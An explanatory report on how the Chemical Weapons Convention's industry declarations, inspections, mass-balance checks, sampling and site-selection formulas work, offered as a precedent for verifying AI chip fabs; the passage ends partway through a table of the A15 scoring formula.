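# Chemical Weapons Convention industry inspections as a precedent for verifying semiconductor fabs

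## What does the Convention ask of chemical plants, and why are they compared with chip fabs?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (the Convention) is a treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 members, called States Parties. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the treaty through a permanent staff, the Secretariat, which includes its inspectors. For a quarter of a century, the inspectors spent much of their time watching governments destroy their declared stockpiles. The United States was the last of eight possessors to finish, in July 2023 (OPCW, 2025).

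The Convention also opens commercial chemical plants to international inspection, with no end date. A company becomes eligible for a routine inspection by making certain chemicals in certain amounts, even if nobody has accused it of anything. The OPCW carried out 200 of these inspections in 2024. Since 2023, several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have cited the OPCW as a precedent. Some would extend the idea to factories that make advanced computer chips. Governments would declare what each factory produces, and international inspectors would check the declarations.

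### The dual-use problem

Chemical weapons are hard to control because most of what is needed to make them is ordinary. A plant that makes an organophosphorus pesticide has the same general kinds of reactors, pumps, pipework and feedstocks that someone would want for producing nerve-agent precursors, the chemicals that react to form the agent. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress until 1995, concluded that neither equipment nor precursors reliably distinguish legitimate from illicit production, because so many types of each could be used to make weapons. It also judged multipurpose plants, which switch between products, easier to convert than single-product plants. A government willing to accept a poor-quality agent, a short shelf life and unsafe working conditions would find production easier still, although it would then have to design munitions, fill them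 and find a way to deliver them.

Individual chemicals also have both military and civilian uses. Armies used phosgene as a weapon in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it in large quantities to make plastics. Thiodiglycol is a solvent in inks and also an ingredient of mustard gas. Banning such chemicals outright would close down a good deal of lawful industry, but if a treaty ignored them, the raw materials for a weapons programme would stay on the open market.

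### A ban on purposes

The drafters dealt with this by defining chemical weapons by their intended purpose. Article II of the Convention counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement, along with military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity. Lawyers and diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the same substance may or may not be a weapon under this rule, depending on what its holder intends.

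The Convention defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, whatever its origin. The definition is not limited to the chemicals on the Convention's lists. Chlorine, for instance, is on none of them and is very widely used in industry, yet attackers have used it as a weapon in recent years, as the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* points out. Releasing chlorine to choke people violates the ban, just as releasing a nerve agent does.

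Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so Article II adds a second condition, that the types and quantities of a chemical must be consistent with the permitted purpose. Types and quantities leave physical traces. Suppose a company holds 50 tonnes of a precursor and sells a product that needs only two. It may have a good reason for holding the other 48, but inspectors can ask what it is and check the answer against records and tanks.

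No organisation could monitor every harmful chemical, so the Convention bases verification on lists of chemicals, called the Schedules, and on a residual category of plants capable of making the listed chemicals. The Schedules determine which sites governments must report and which of those the OPCW may routinely visit. They are not a list of banned chemicals, since companies may lawfully trade in most of the chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3, and a chemical on no Schedule can still be a weapon.

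### Four categories of site

The three Schedules run roughly from the least to the most commercial use. Under the criteria in the OPCW (2019) guide to the lists, Schedule 1 holds chemicals that states have developed, produced, stockpiled or used as weapons, or that pose a comparably high risk. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses and could serve as weapons or as immediate precursors to them. Schedule 3 covers former weapons and precursors that industry makes in bulk. The fourth category, other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), covers sites that make organic chemicals not on any Schedule.

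The Convention's Verification Annex, which governs declarations and inspections, sets the rules for all four categories. The thresholds below come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, which gives those for Schedule 1 in *Verification Annex, Part VI* and those for the other categories in Parts VII, VIII and IX. The site counts are the OPCW's, as of 31 December 2024.

| Category | Example | Declaration threshold (per year) | Inspection threshold (per year) | Declarable sites | Inspectable sites |
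|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | More than 100 g for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes; any amount for protective purposes or at a country's single small-scale facility | Every declared facility | 28 | 28 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ink solvent and mustard gas precursor | More than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical (1 tonne for thiodiglycol) | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes (10 tonnes for thiodiglycol) | 457 | 229 |
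| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | More than 30 tonnes of one chemical | More than 200 tonnes in total of chemicals above the declaration threshold | 400 | 374 |
| OCPF | A plant making malathion, an insecticide | More than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in total, or more than 30 tonnes of one PSF chemical at a plant | More than 200 tonnes | 4,617 | 4,441 |
| Total | | | | 5,502 | 5,072 |

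Schedule 1 hardly affects commercial industry. A State Party may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Apart from small amounts made elsewhere, each country must produce them at a single small-scale facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres and the production lines may not run continuously. An inspector can confirm these equipment limits by looking. Twenty-four States Parties had such facilities to declare in 2024.

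Schedule 2 thresholds apply to processing and consumption as well as production, so a firm that buys thiodiglycol and converts it into something else has to report. The rule covers the three previous calendar years and the next one, so a plant can't avoid reporting by pausing for a season. The inspection thresholds are ten times the declaration thresholds. About half the declared Schedule 2 sites fall between the two, which means their governments report them but the OPCW does not routinely inspect them. Schedule 3 sites have to be declared only for production.

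OCPFs are by far the largest category, making up 84 per cent of declarable sites at the end of 2024 and 88 per cent of inspectable ones. They are unusual because none of them qualifies on account of a dangerous product. The UK National Authority, the government office that handles the Convention in Britain, tells companies in *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* that their "versatile production capabilities" make them relevant. India's CWC National Authority gives much the same reason, that such facilities can easily be misused.

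According to the National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies, the planned inspection system at first covered only facilities known to produce chemicals on the Schedules. Then it emerged that Saddam Hussein's government had taken over pesticide plants in Iraq to make chemical weapons agents. Under the planned system, inspectors would have had no reason to look at a plant that declared only pesticides, so in the early 1990s the negotiators added a requirement to declare OCPFs as well.

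Among these plants, the Convention singles out those that make PSF chemicals, which are unlisted organic chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. It does so because a plant that already handles these elements has some of the equipment and experience needed to make chemical weapons. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, the nerve agent VX contains phosphorus and sulfur, and mustard gas contains sulfur. Governments must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a single PSF chemical, while the threshold for other organic chemicals is 200 tonnes in total. Sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons are exempt.

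A plant making 100 tonnes of a PSF chemical must be declared, but the OPCW may not routinely inspect it unless the site's total output of unlisted organic chemicals exceeds 200 tonnes. Under these rules, the 176 OCPFs that were declarable but not inspectable in 2024 should be sites of this kind. Below the declaration thresholds, there is no site-level reporting of OCPFs. A plant making 150 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals a year doesn't have to report to the OPCW, even though the treaty limits an entire country to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals. The thresholds limit the workload and the burden on small firms, but they also leave some capable plants outside the system.

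### One declaration, from company to Secretariat

The OPCW learns about plants from governments. Each State Party has a National Authority that collects information from companies, sends it to The Hague and later escorts the inspectors. For example, suppose a British company made 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol at one of its plants in 2025.

The company first registers with the National Authority's online Declaration Database and names its company secretary or registrar as the legal contact for the site. It then completes an Annual Past Declaration, as the UK National Authority's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* describes. The Verification Annex prescribes the contents for Schedule 2 in some detail. They include:

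- the chemical's name, structural formula and registry number;
- the amounts produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the year;
- the purposes, such as sale to other firms at home or direct export to named countries;
- the plant's location within the site, down to the building number;
- its production capacity for the chemical, and whether it is a dedicated or a multipurpose plant.

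The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires companies to file, and the government department that houses the National Authority can prosecute those that don't. The National Authority compiles the company's figures with everyone else's and must get them to the Secretariat within 90 days of the end of the year. The site is now open to inspection because the 12 tonnes exceed the 10-tonne threshold. If the company had made half a tonne, the quantity would have gone only into the country's aggregate figures, and that declaration alone would not have opened the site to inspection.

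In a second declaration, due at least 60 days before the new year, the government must report what the plant expects to make, process or consume that year, and when. If the company later decides on an extra production campaign, the government must declare it at least five days before it begins. Making thiodiglycol in an undeclared campaign therefore breaks the rules even if all of it goes into ink.

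The Secretariat offers governments software for preparing declarations and a secure system for sending them. By the end of 2024, 126 active users from 66 States Parties had registered for the system. Other States Parties may ask the Secretariat for the list of declared Schedule 2 sites, with their owners and the chemicals concerned, but the Annex does not require it to share the quantities.

The declarations vary in quality. Of the 102 States Parties that filed declarations on past activities in 2024, 76 met the deadline. The Secretariat can also compare one government's reported exports with another's reported imports, but the OPCW reported discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold in 2023. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January. But when seven in ten of these large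 transfers fail to match, the Secretariat can learn very little from a mismatch alone about whether anyone has diverted a chemical.

An OCPF declaration requires much less information. The government gives the site's name, owner and address, its main activities, the approximate number of relevant plants and a tonnage band such as "1,000 to 10,000 tonnes". The main activities are given as product group codes, which are listed in the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). The Annex does not require the government to name any chemicals. The UK National Authority advises companies to prepare a thorough briefing because inspectors arrive with little or no knowledge of the site's manufacturing processes. So for the great majority of sites, a declaration establishes that a plant exists and roughly how big it is, but does not give inspectors a product list to compare with a production log.

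### Fabs and the undeclared run

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, 300 millimetres across in advanced plants. Machines build up the circuits layer by layer over weeks or months, and the wafer is then cut into individual chips. A foundry is a company that runs fabs to make chips that other firms design. TSMC of Taiwan, for example, makes chips for the American company Nvidia. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with a name such as "3-nanometre". Smaller numbers mean newer technology and more densely packed transistors, though the number no longer measures any part of the chip. An AI chip is a processor designed for the large amount of parallel arithmetic involved in training and running AI models. The most capable AI chips are made on advanced nodes.

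A foundry's fab resembles a multipurpose chemical plant because the same production line can make both phone processors and AI chips. The circuit pattern comes from a set of masks, the plates that carry the design, and operators change the masks between orders. Much of the equipment and many of the materials stay the same. Someone who counted the machines would learn what the fab is able to make, and perhaps how much, but not which chips it had made.

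If governments agreed to declare how many AI chips each fab produces, a declared fab could admit inspectors and still make chips that it leaves out of its figures. It could make extra wafers of a product it openly makes, or make AI chips and record them as something else. Similarly, a declared chemical plant can make more of a listed chemical than it reports, or use a line that normally makes pesticide to produce a chemical it does not report at all.

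At Schedule 2 sites, the Convention's inspectors check that production, processing and consumption match the declared levels and that nobody has diverted the chemical to a prohibited use. A particular aim at every Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and OCPF site is to verify that no Schedule 1 chemical is present and, especially, that none is being produced. Routine inspections don't cover plants that no government has declared. For those, the Convention provides the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit at another State Party's request.

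A fab agreement would draw on more than one of the Convention's categories. It would cover fabs because of what their equipment can do, which is also why the Convention covers OCPFs. But if AI chips remained lawful, finding one on the line would not be evidence of a violation, and inspectors would need to check whether the number of chips matched the declaration. That is closer to a Schedule 2 inspection, which covers 229 sites and relies on detailed figures, than to the OPCW's visits to the 4,441 inspectable OCPFs.

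## What happens when OPCW inspectors visit a commercial plant?

A routine inspection of a commercial plant normally takes two to four inspectors one to four days, plus up to a day to write the report. The team arrives with a copy of the declaration, walks round the site with government escorts and goes through the company's records. Occasionally it also tests samples for listed chemicals. The British thiodiglycol maker in the earlier example could receive such a visit.

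### Notice and arrival

The Secretariat notifies the government of an inspection, and the government tells the company. Acts Online's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires at least 48 hours' notice before the team arrives at a Schedule 2 site such as this one. The minimum is 120 hours for a Schedule 3 site or an OCPF. The UK National Authority telephones the company as soon as it hears from the Secretariat, then confirms in writing the arrival time, the inspectors' names and the focus of the inspection.

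Five days' notice is long enough to clean out a reactor and drive drums off the site, but rewriting a year of invoices and production logs so that they all agree is harder. The notice period could get longer, as the OPCW lists an "increase in notification days" among the subjects that States Parties discussed in 2024.

In the United States, the government takes the extra step of asking the company for consent and applies for an administrative warrant if the company refuses, according to the *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The Bureau also offers to send staff ahead of the inspectors to help the company prepare.

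The inspectors fly in through a designated airport, one of six in Britain, where officials check their United Nations passports and open the inspection mandate, which sets out the OPCW Director-General's instructions on the site, the team and the aims of the visit. A technical adviser checks the team's equipment, which travels in sealed bags, against a list of approved items. The host government must get the team to the plant within 12 hours of its arrival in the country. In Britain, the escort usually consists of two officials and an adviser from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down, and stays for the whole inspection.

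### Briefing, tour and records

The company opens the visit with a briefing, which may last no more than three hours and usually takes about one. The OPCW recommends that Schedule 2 sites use the briefing to describe the reactions they run, what their vessels are made of, and whether they produce in batches or continuously. The company should also list every scheduled chemical on the premises, including any below the thresholds, and show a site plan that marks other companies inside the same boundary.

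The inspectors' rights of access apply to the declared plant site, which may be smaller than the area inside the company's fence. The Bureau of Industry and Security asks American companies to explain any difference to the escorts before the inspectors arrive. A building that another operator runs behind the same gate is not part of the declared site, and inspectors on a routine inspection have no general right to enter it.

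After the briefing, the team sets up in a lockable room, which it seals whenever it leaves. It may take a quick tour of the site by car or on foot. It then proposes an inspection plan that lists the areas it wants to see and rough timings. The company and the escorts can ask for changes, for instance if a plant manager is away on one of the days.

The physical inspection goes well beyond the plant that makes the declared chemical. According to the UK National Authority, inspectors typically also ask to see:

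- control rooms, pilot plants and disused plants;
- stores for raw materials and finished products;
- laboratories and maintenance workshops;
- waste treatment facilities;
- first-aid rooms, fire stations and security offices.

Inspectors may ask staff to unlock buildings, answer questions and produce documents. At the reactors, they follow the process lines and look at the outside of the vessels. They don't operate equipment, so to find out how much is in a tank, they watch an employee measure it.

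The inspectors then check records, mostly at a desk. The check covers the current year up to the day of the visit, plus the three previous calendar years at Schedule 2 sites or one previous year at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. The company shows how it arrived at the figures in its declaration, and the inspectors trace those figures back to production records, invoices, delivery notes and stock counts. They may view entries in the company's accounting system on screen as well as records on paper.

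### Preliminary findings and the final report

The team has up to 24 hours after finishing its checks to write its preliminary findings. The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) set out much of the content in paired columns, one for what the government declared and one for what the inspectors verified. The company and the escorts read the draft, point out mistakes and raise any concerns about sensitive business information. The team leader and the National Authority then sign it.

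Back in The Hague, the team leader reviews the findings with supervisors and may revise the report. The government usually receives the final version about two weeks later and can comment on it. The report, with any comments, goes to the Director-General within 30 days of the end of the inspection. If the inspectors disagree with one another, an annex records their differing observations.

The inspection report sorts problems by seriousness rather than giving the company a pass or fail mark. Inspectors list small errors, such as an outdated owner's name or a wrong product group code, under "gather further information", and the government can correct them in its next declaration. An "issue requiring further attention" is a more substantial error, such as a plant missing from the declaration or badly wrong production figures. The government has to follow it up, for example by correcting and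 resubmitting the declaration.

Inspectors record an "uncertainty" when they cannot reach a conclusion. The company may have lacked the records needed to check quantities, or kept inspectors out of buildings they had to see to rule out Schedule 1 production. Other governments learn from an uncertainty that the OPCW could not confirm compliance at that site, so it attracts a good deal of attention, even though it doesn't mean the team found evidence of a weapon.

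### How the rules differ by category

The Convention gives inspectors the most time and the strongest rights at Schedule 2 sites. The inspector-days in the table below are averages calculated from the OPCW's 2024 totals.

| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Maximum time on site, unless both sides agree to extend it | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
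| Aims | Confirm declared levels of production, processing and consumption; confirm that nobody has diverted the chemical; confirm that no Schedule 1 chemical is present | Confirm that activities match the declaration; confirm that no Schedule 1 chemical is present | Same as Schedule 3 |
| Facility agreement | Yes, unless both sides agree that it is unnecessary | Only if the State Party asks | Only if the State Party asks |
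| Access to the declared plants | By right | By right | By right, but the State Party may manage it |
| Access to the rest of the plant site | To clear up an ambiguity, under the facility agreement or managed access | To clear up an ambiguity, to an extent both sides agree | To clear up an ambiguity, to an extent both sides agree |
| Access to records | By right, as far as the aims require | If the State Party and the Secretariat agree that it would help | If the State Party and the Secretariat agree that it would help |
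| Average effort per inspection in 2024 | 18 inspector-days | 10 inspector-days | 8 inspector-days |

A facility agreement settles in advance how the OPCW will inspect one site. Under Part VII of the Verification Annex, the State Party and the OPCW must conclude it within 90 days of the initial inspection. It follows a standard model and specifies how often and how intensively inspectors will visit and what procedures they will follow, so the two sides don't have to negotiate these points at every visit. For OCPFs, Part IX says there is no such agreement unless the State Party wants one. Without one, the team has to work out the details with the escorts when it arrives.

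Managed access lets a government limit what inspectors see as long as they can still assess compliance. It also applies more broadly at OCPFs, where it covers even the declared plants.

The need to agree on access to records probably makes little difference in Britain. The UK National Authority advises OCPFs to have production, purchase and dispatch records ready, and the government can prosecute companies that keep inadequate records or give inspectors too little access. But a government that wanted to show inspectors less could withhold more at an OCPF than at a Schedule 2 site.

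Inspectors also have little time. They could ask to work around the clock, but in practice they keep to the site's normal hours as far as possible, so a 24-hour inspection amounts to little more than one working day. At a site with many plants, the team has to choose which ones to look at closely.

### Checking the quantities

A company that diverted a declared chemical would have to account for the missing material somehow. Inspectors look for the gap with a mass balance, which compares everything the site bought or made with everything it used, sold or threw away:

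expected closing stock = opening stock + production + purchases + imports − use on site − domestic sales − exports − waste and losses

Inspectors then compare the expected stock with what is in the tanks. According to the OPCW's report template, governments declare some of the quantities needed for this comparison, such as production, imports and exports, but not stocks or the amounts bought and sold within the country. Inspectors have to establish the rest from the company's records.

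The following figures are invented. They cover the 12 months up to the day of the inspection at a plant that makes one Schedule 2 chemical and does not buy or import any of it.

| Item (invented figures) | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20 |
| Production | +400 |
| Use on site | −150 |
| Domestic sales | −180 |
| Exports | −55 |
| Recorded waste and losses | −5 |
| Expected closing stock | 30 |
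| Stock measured in the tanks | 24 |
| Unexplained difference | 6 |

Six tonnes are missing, or 1.5 per cent of production. Someone may have taken them, but a tank gauge may also be reading low, staff may have washed some of the chemical out of the pipes without recording it, or a shipment that left on Monday may not have been entered in the sales ledger until Wednesday. The company has to explain the gap, and the inspectors can check its explanation against calibration certificates, waste records and delivery notes. The OPCW recommends that companies work out the balance in advance so that they can find such gaps and prepare their explanations. This speeds up inspections of honest companies, but it also gives a company that is hiding a diversion time to prepare a false explanation.

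The calculation depends on accurate production records. Suppose the plant made 420 tonnes but recorded 400 and removed the other 20 before the inspectors came. Every line of the table would be the same. Inspectors have to look at the raw materials to find the extra 20 tonnes.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the plant normally needs 0.80 tonnes of its main raw material per tonne of product. The 400 tonnes of product it recorded should have required 320 tonnes of raw material. Purchase and stock records show that it used 336 tonnes, enough for 420 tonnes of product at the normal rate. This discrepancy looks like evidence of undeclared production.

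However, yields vary. Over the years, the plant might have needed anything from 0.78 to 0.84 tonnes of raw material per tonne of product, because temperatures drift and catalysts wear out. Then 336 tonnes is consistent with any output between 400 and about 431 tonnes. The recorded 400 tonnes is at the bottom of that range, but the inspectors could not reject it on this evidence alone. The plant could hide 20 tonnes, twice the inspection threshold for most Schedule 2 chemicals, within the ordinary variation of the process.

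If the company blames a poor yield, it must still account for the raw material that didn't become product, which usually ends up in by-products or waste. Inspectors can check this explanation against waste and emissions analyses, which the OPCW includes among the records its inspectors generally request. They can also compare the monthly summaries with batch records and daily stock readings to see whether the company's recording system is reliable. To hide 20 tonnes, a company might have to falsify several sets of records and keep them consistent, while its suppliers kept their own copies of the invoices.

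Variation can hide more material at a larger plant. The gap between 0.80 and 0.84 is 5 per cent, which is 500 tonnes at a plant making 10,000 tonnes a year. A mass balance is therefore good at detecting the loss of a large share of a plant's output, but much weaker at detecting the loss of a small share, even when that share is hundreds of tonnes.

Inspectors don't normally have to perform a mass balance at OCPFs. The UK National Authority describes it as a check for sites with scheduled chemicals. At an OCPF, inspectors verify the total tonnage of relevant chemicals the site produced in the previous year. Governments declare that total only as a broad band, so an extra 20 tonnes would rarely move a site into a different band. OCPFs accounted for 137 of the OPCW's 200 industry inspections in 2024.

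### Checking the equipment

Inspectors at an OCPF rely more on checking whether the equipment suits the products the company describes. Making some very toxic or corrosive chemicals requires equipment that ordinary products do not need. The UK National Authority tells companies to expect questions about the number and size of their corrosion-resistant reactors, such as vessels lined with glass or made of Hastelloy, a nickel alloy. Inspectors also ask about temperature and pressure ranges, air filters, vapour detectors and high-security fencing. In laboratories, they check whether the instruments fit the work the company says it does there.

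The first-aid room is on the list because its contents can show what the site is protecting its workers from. A stock of nerve-agent antidote would be hard to explain at a site that made only paint resins, but it could be normal at a pesticide plant. Some insecticides act on the body the same way as nerve agents, and doctors treat poisoning by either with some of the same drugs.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that equipment alone seldom shows whether a plant is making chemical weapons. Pharmaceutical companies, for example, routinely use glass-lined reactors. Inspectors therefore look for equipment that doesn't fit the company's account of the plant, such as elaborate air filtration in a building said to make a harmless plasticiser.

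Inspectors can also ask what a plant was doing when it was not making its declared product. The OPCW's template for Schedule 2 sites compares declared and verified production capacity, and under the UK guidance, companies should have a year of downtime and maintenance records ready. If a plant could make 1,000 tonnes in a year but recorded only 400, it must have been idle, running slowly or making something else for much of the time. If the company says a production line stood idle for six weeks, but the maintenance log shows that technicians replaced worn pump seals twice in that period, inspectors would have good reason to ask what the line had been processing.

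### Testing samples

A mass balance can reveal that tonnes of a known chemical are missing. Inspectors take samples at commercial sites mainly to check that no undeclared scheduled chemicals are present. A trace in a pipe can reveal such a chemical, but it does not show how much the plant made.

Site employees take the samples while inspectors and escorts watch. The company and the National Authority agree the sampling points with the inspection team beforehand. The inspectors normally analyse the samples on site with their own instruments, or nearby if the plant has no suitable room. As a last resort, and with the government's agreement, they can send samples to laboratories that the OPCW has designated after proficiency tests. At the end of 2024, 30 laboratories in 25 countries were designated for environmental samples.

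The standard method combines two instruments, a gas chromatograph and a mass spectrometer. It works roughly as follows:

1. An inspector dissolves or extracts the sample in a solvent. Some chemicals, including certain breakdown products of nerve agents, do not evaporate easily, so the inspector first converts them into a form that does.
2. The gas chromatograph heats a tiny amount of the liquid until it evaporates, and a stream of gas carries the vapour through a long, very thin tube. Different chemicals cling to the coating inside the tube to different degrees, so they come out at different times.
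3. As each chemical comes out, the mass spectrometer hits its molecules with electrons. The molecules break into charged fragments, which the instrument sorts by the ratio of their mass to their charge.
4. Software compares the pattern of fragments, and the time the chemical took to come through the tube, with reference data for known chemicals.

The reference data come from the OPCW Central Analytical Database, a library of measurements for chemicals relevant to the Convention. It includes scheduled chemicals and related compounds, such as their breakdown products. A breakdown product can show that a chemical was present even after the plant has used it up or washed it away.

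A sample from a working plant may also contain dozens of chemicals unrelated to the Convention, some of which may be trade secrets. The inspectors therefore use software with a restricted mode that displays a result only when a substance matches an entry on the approved list. They can see whether a listed chemical is present, but not what else is in the sample.

This protects the company but limits what inspectors can find. The software would miss an unlisted chemical intended as a weapon if the database had no entry for it. It can also produce false matches when two chemicals break into similar fragments. In its template, the OPCW asks inspectors to report any false matches and explain how they ruled them out.

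### How often the OPCW takes samples

The Verification Annex makes sampling part of the procedure at Schedule 2 sites and optional at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. In practice, sampling is unusual at all three types of site. The OPCW has published annual counts of industry inspections, and of those that involved sampling, through 2024.

| Year | Industry inspections | With sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 241 | 11 |
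| 2016 | 241 | 11 |
| 2017 | 241 | 10 |
| 2018 | 241 | 9 |
| 2019 | 241 | 6 |
| 2020 | 82 | 1 |
| 2021 | 80 | 0 |
| 2022 | 160 | 0 |
| 2023 | 196 | 1 |
| 2024 | 200 | 6 |

Over the ten years, inspectors took samples on 55 of 1,923 inspections, or about one in 35. On the rest, any conclusion that a site was free of Schedule 1 chemicals rested on what inspectors saw, what staff told them and the site's records. Most sampling takes place at Schedule 2 sites. Inspectors took samples on six inspections in 2024, so they sampled on at most one in seven of that year's 42 Schedule 2 inspections.

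The COVID-19 pandemic explains the low figures for 2020 and 2021, when the OPCW could carry out only a third of its usual inspections. But the number of inspections with sampling had already fallen from 11 to 6 between 2015 and 2019, while the total number of inspections stayed the same. Sampling was also slow to return, taking place in only one of the 356 inspections in 2022 and 2023.

Governments cannot refuse sampling, so it is probably rare for practical reasons. Sampling usually adds two inspectors to the team, according to the UK National Authority. They need about 20 square metres of laboratory space at or near the plant, with electricity, water and preferably a fume cupboard, and their instruments may have to stay on overnight. The OPCW has to ship the equipment directly to the site, where officials check it before use. Because of these preparations, the National Authority knows before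 the team arrives that sampling will take place. This gives a company with something to hide a reason to clean its equipment, although traces can survive in seals, pipe joints and waste tanks. At an OCPF or a Schedule 3 site, setting up the instruments and running the samples could also take up much of the inspectors' 24 hours.

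## How does the OPCW choose which plants to inspect?

The OPCW decides how often to visit each Schedule 2 site by assessing its risk, and it chooses Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs by weighted random draw. It has to be selective because about 5,000 sites are open to inspection and it carried out only 200 industry inspections in 2024. The table shows how much of each category the OPCW inspected that year, according to its own figures. The last column gives the number of inspectable sites per inspection.

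| Category | Share of inspectable sites inspected in 2024 | Years needed to visit every site once at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 39% | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 18% | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 3% | 37 |
| OCPF | 3% | 32 |

At the 2024 rate, more than two-thirds of OCPFs would go a decade without an inspection. A fab agreement would cover far fewer sites, so inspectors could visit each one more often. These OCPF figures are averages, and a particular plant's chance of inspection depends on what it makes and, to a surprising degree, on which country it is in.

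### Risk assessment at Schedule 2 sites

Under the Verification Annex, a newly declared Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold should receive its first inspection within a year. During that visit, the inspectors assess how much risk the site poses to the Convention's aims. The Secretariat uses their assessment to decide how thoroughly and how often to inspect the site again, up to twice a year.

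Less than three weeks after the Convention entered into force, States Parties agreed on what the inspectors should consider. The OPCW's *Assessment of the Risk Posed by a Schedule 2 Facility* (1997) groups the factors by whether they concern the chemicals, the plant site or the activities there. For the chemicals, inspectors look at toxicity, the amounts usually stored and how closely the molecules resemble those on Schedule 1. They also consider whether a chemical is only one production stage away from a Schedule 1 chemical.

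The factors for the plant site include corrosion-resistant equipment and high-security fencing, which inspectors also look for at OCPFs. They also include airlocks, ventilation that keeps the air pressure inside a building lower than outside, isolated control rooms, the staff's background and experience, and whether the plant can switch products.

The company's conduct during the inspection can also affect how soon inspectors return. The 1997 list includes excessive restrictions on access to records, raw material stores and waste areas, and limits on contact with operating staff.

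States Parties did not assign points to these factors. They warned that fixed factors alone might not be enough to decide how often to inspect a plant, and that no combination of them necessarily indicates a prohibited activity. Inspectors also have to allow for climate, national law and local safety standards. For example, a plant in a cold country may enclose equipment that a plant in a warm one would leave in the open.

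In 2000, the Secretariat sorted Schedule 2 sites into three groups according to their chemicals, quantities and activities. Switzerland welcomed this simplification in *Risk Assessment of the Different Types of Plant Sites/Facilities* (2008) but proposed different boundaries between the groups. In the table below, Part A means the toxic chemicals on Schedule 2, and Part B means the precursors, such as thiodiglycol. Quantities are per year.

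| Risk | Secretariat, 2000 | Swiss proposal, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Producing more than 500 tonnes of Part B chemicals, or producing Part A chemicals | Producing more than 500 tonnes of Part B chemicals, or producing, processing or consuming Part A chemicals |
| Middle | Producing 1 to 500 tonnes of Part B chemicals, or processing or consuming more than 100 tonnes | Producing or consuming up to 500 tonnes of Part B chemicals |
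| Lowest | Processing or consuming 1 to 100 tonnes of Part B chemicals | Processing Part B chemicals |

The British company that makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol would be in the middle group under either scheme. The disagreement was about companies that buy a chemical rather than make it. Under the Convention, a site "processes" a chemical when it mixes or formulates it without changing it, and "consumes" a chemical when it converts it into something else by a chemical reaction. Switzerland pointed out that processing often needs only a simple mixing vessel, as when a foam manufacturer blends in a flame retardant. Companies that consume these chemicals tend to have corrosion-resistant reactors that can make many other products. The distinction affected a large share of Schedule 2 sites, since 173 of the 471 declared in 2006 only processed the chemicals.

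By the end of 2007, inspectors had visited inspectable Schedule 2 sites an average of 2.9 times each, but had made only about one visit for every two inspectable Schedule 3 sites. In 2024, the OPCW was still consulting States Parties on site selection and risk assessment for Schedule 2, among other subjects.

### How the OCPF draw developed

The Secretariat has less freedom with OCPFs. Part IX of the Verification Annex requires it to select them at random, with the odds weighted by three factors:

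- an equitable geographical distribution of inspections;
- the information the Secretariat has about each site and its activities;
- proposals by States Parties, on a basis that they still had to agree.

States Parties have not agreed on how to use the third factor, their own proposals for which plants to inspect. A government might use its proposals to send inspectors to a commercial or political rival, so any agreement would probably need safeguards against that. The Secretariat has worked without this factor since inspections began, which is why it calls its method "interim". The current version took effect in January 2012.

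When the inspections began in 2000, the Secretariat first drew a country, with every country equally likely, and then drew a plant site within it (Gulay and Forman, *Data Analytics and the CWC*, 2015). Gulay and Forman both worked at the Secretariat, where Gulay ran the data analytics section. A country with four sites was as likely to be drawn as a country with 400, so a site in the country with four was, on average, 100 times as likely to be drawn.

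In 2007, the Director-General introduced a method that drew plant sites in a single step. A country's chance of inspection now depended on how many sites it had and how relevant they were to the Convention, as estimated by a formula called A14. The Secretariat used this method for inspections from 2008 to 2011.

Governments wanted the draw to focus more on relevant plants. The Convention's 2008 review conference had called this desirable, and the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body, repeated the point twice in 2010. The Council then appointed two ambassadors to lead consultations, and they recommended changes that would not require States Parties to declare any more information. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011) adopted their two main ideas. The Secretariat would revise the formula and draw sites from several pools instead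 of one.

### The A15 score

The revised formula, A15, gives each OCPF a score:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of plants at the site that make unlisted organic chemicals, including PSF chemicals | The number itself, which the formula raises to the power 1.5 |
| M | The site's yearly production | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes; 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for 10,000 tonnes or more |
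| G | The site's main products, by product group code | 1, 3 or 7 |
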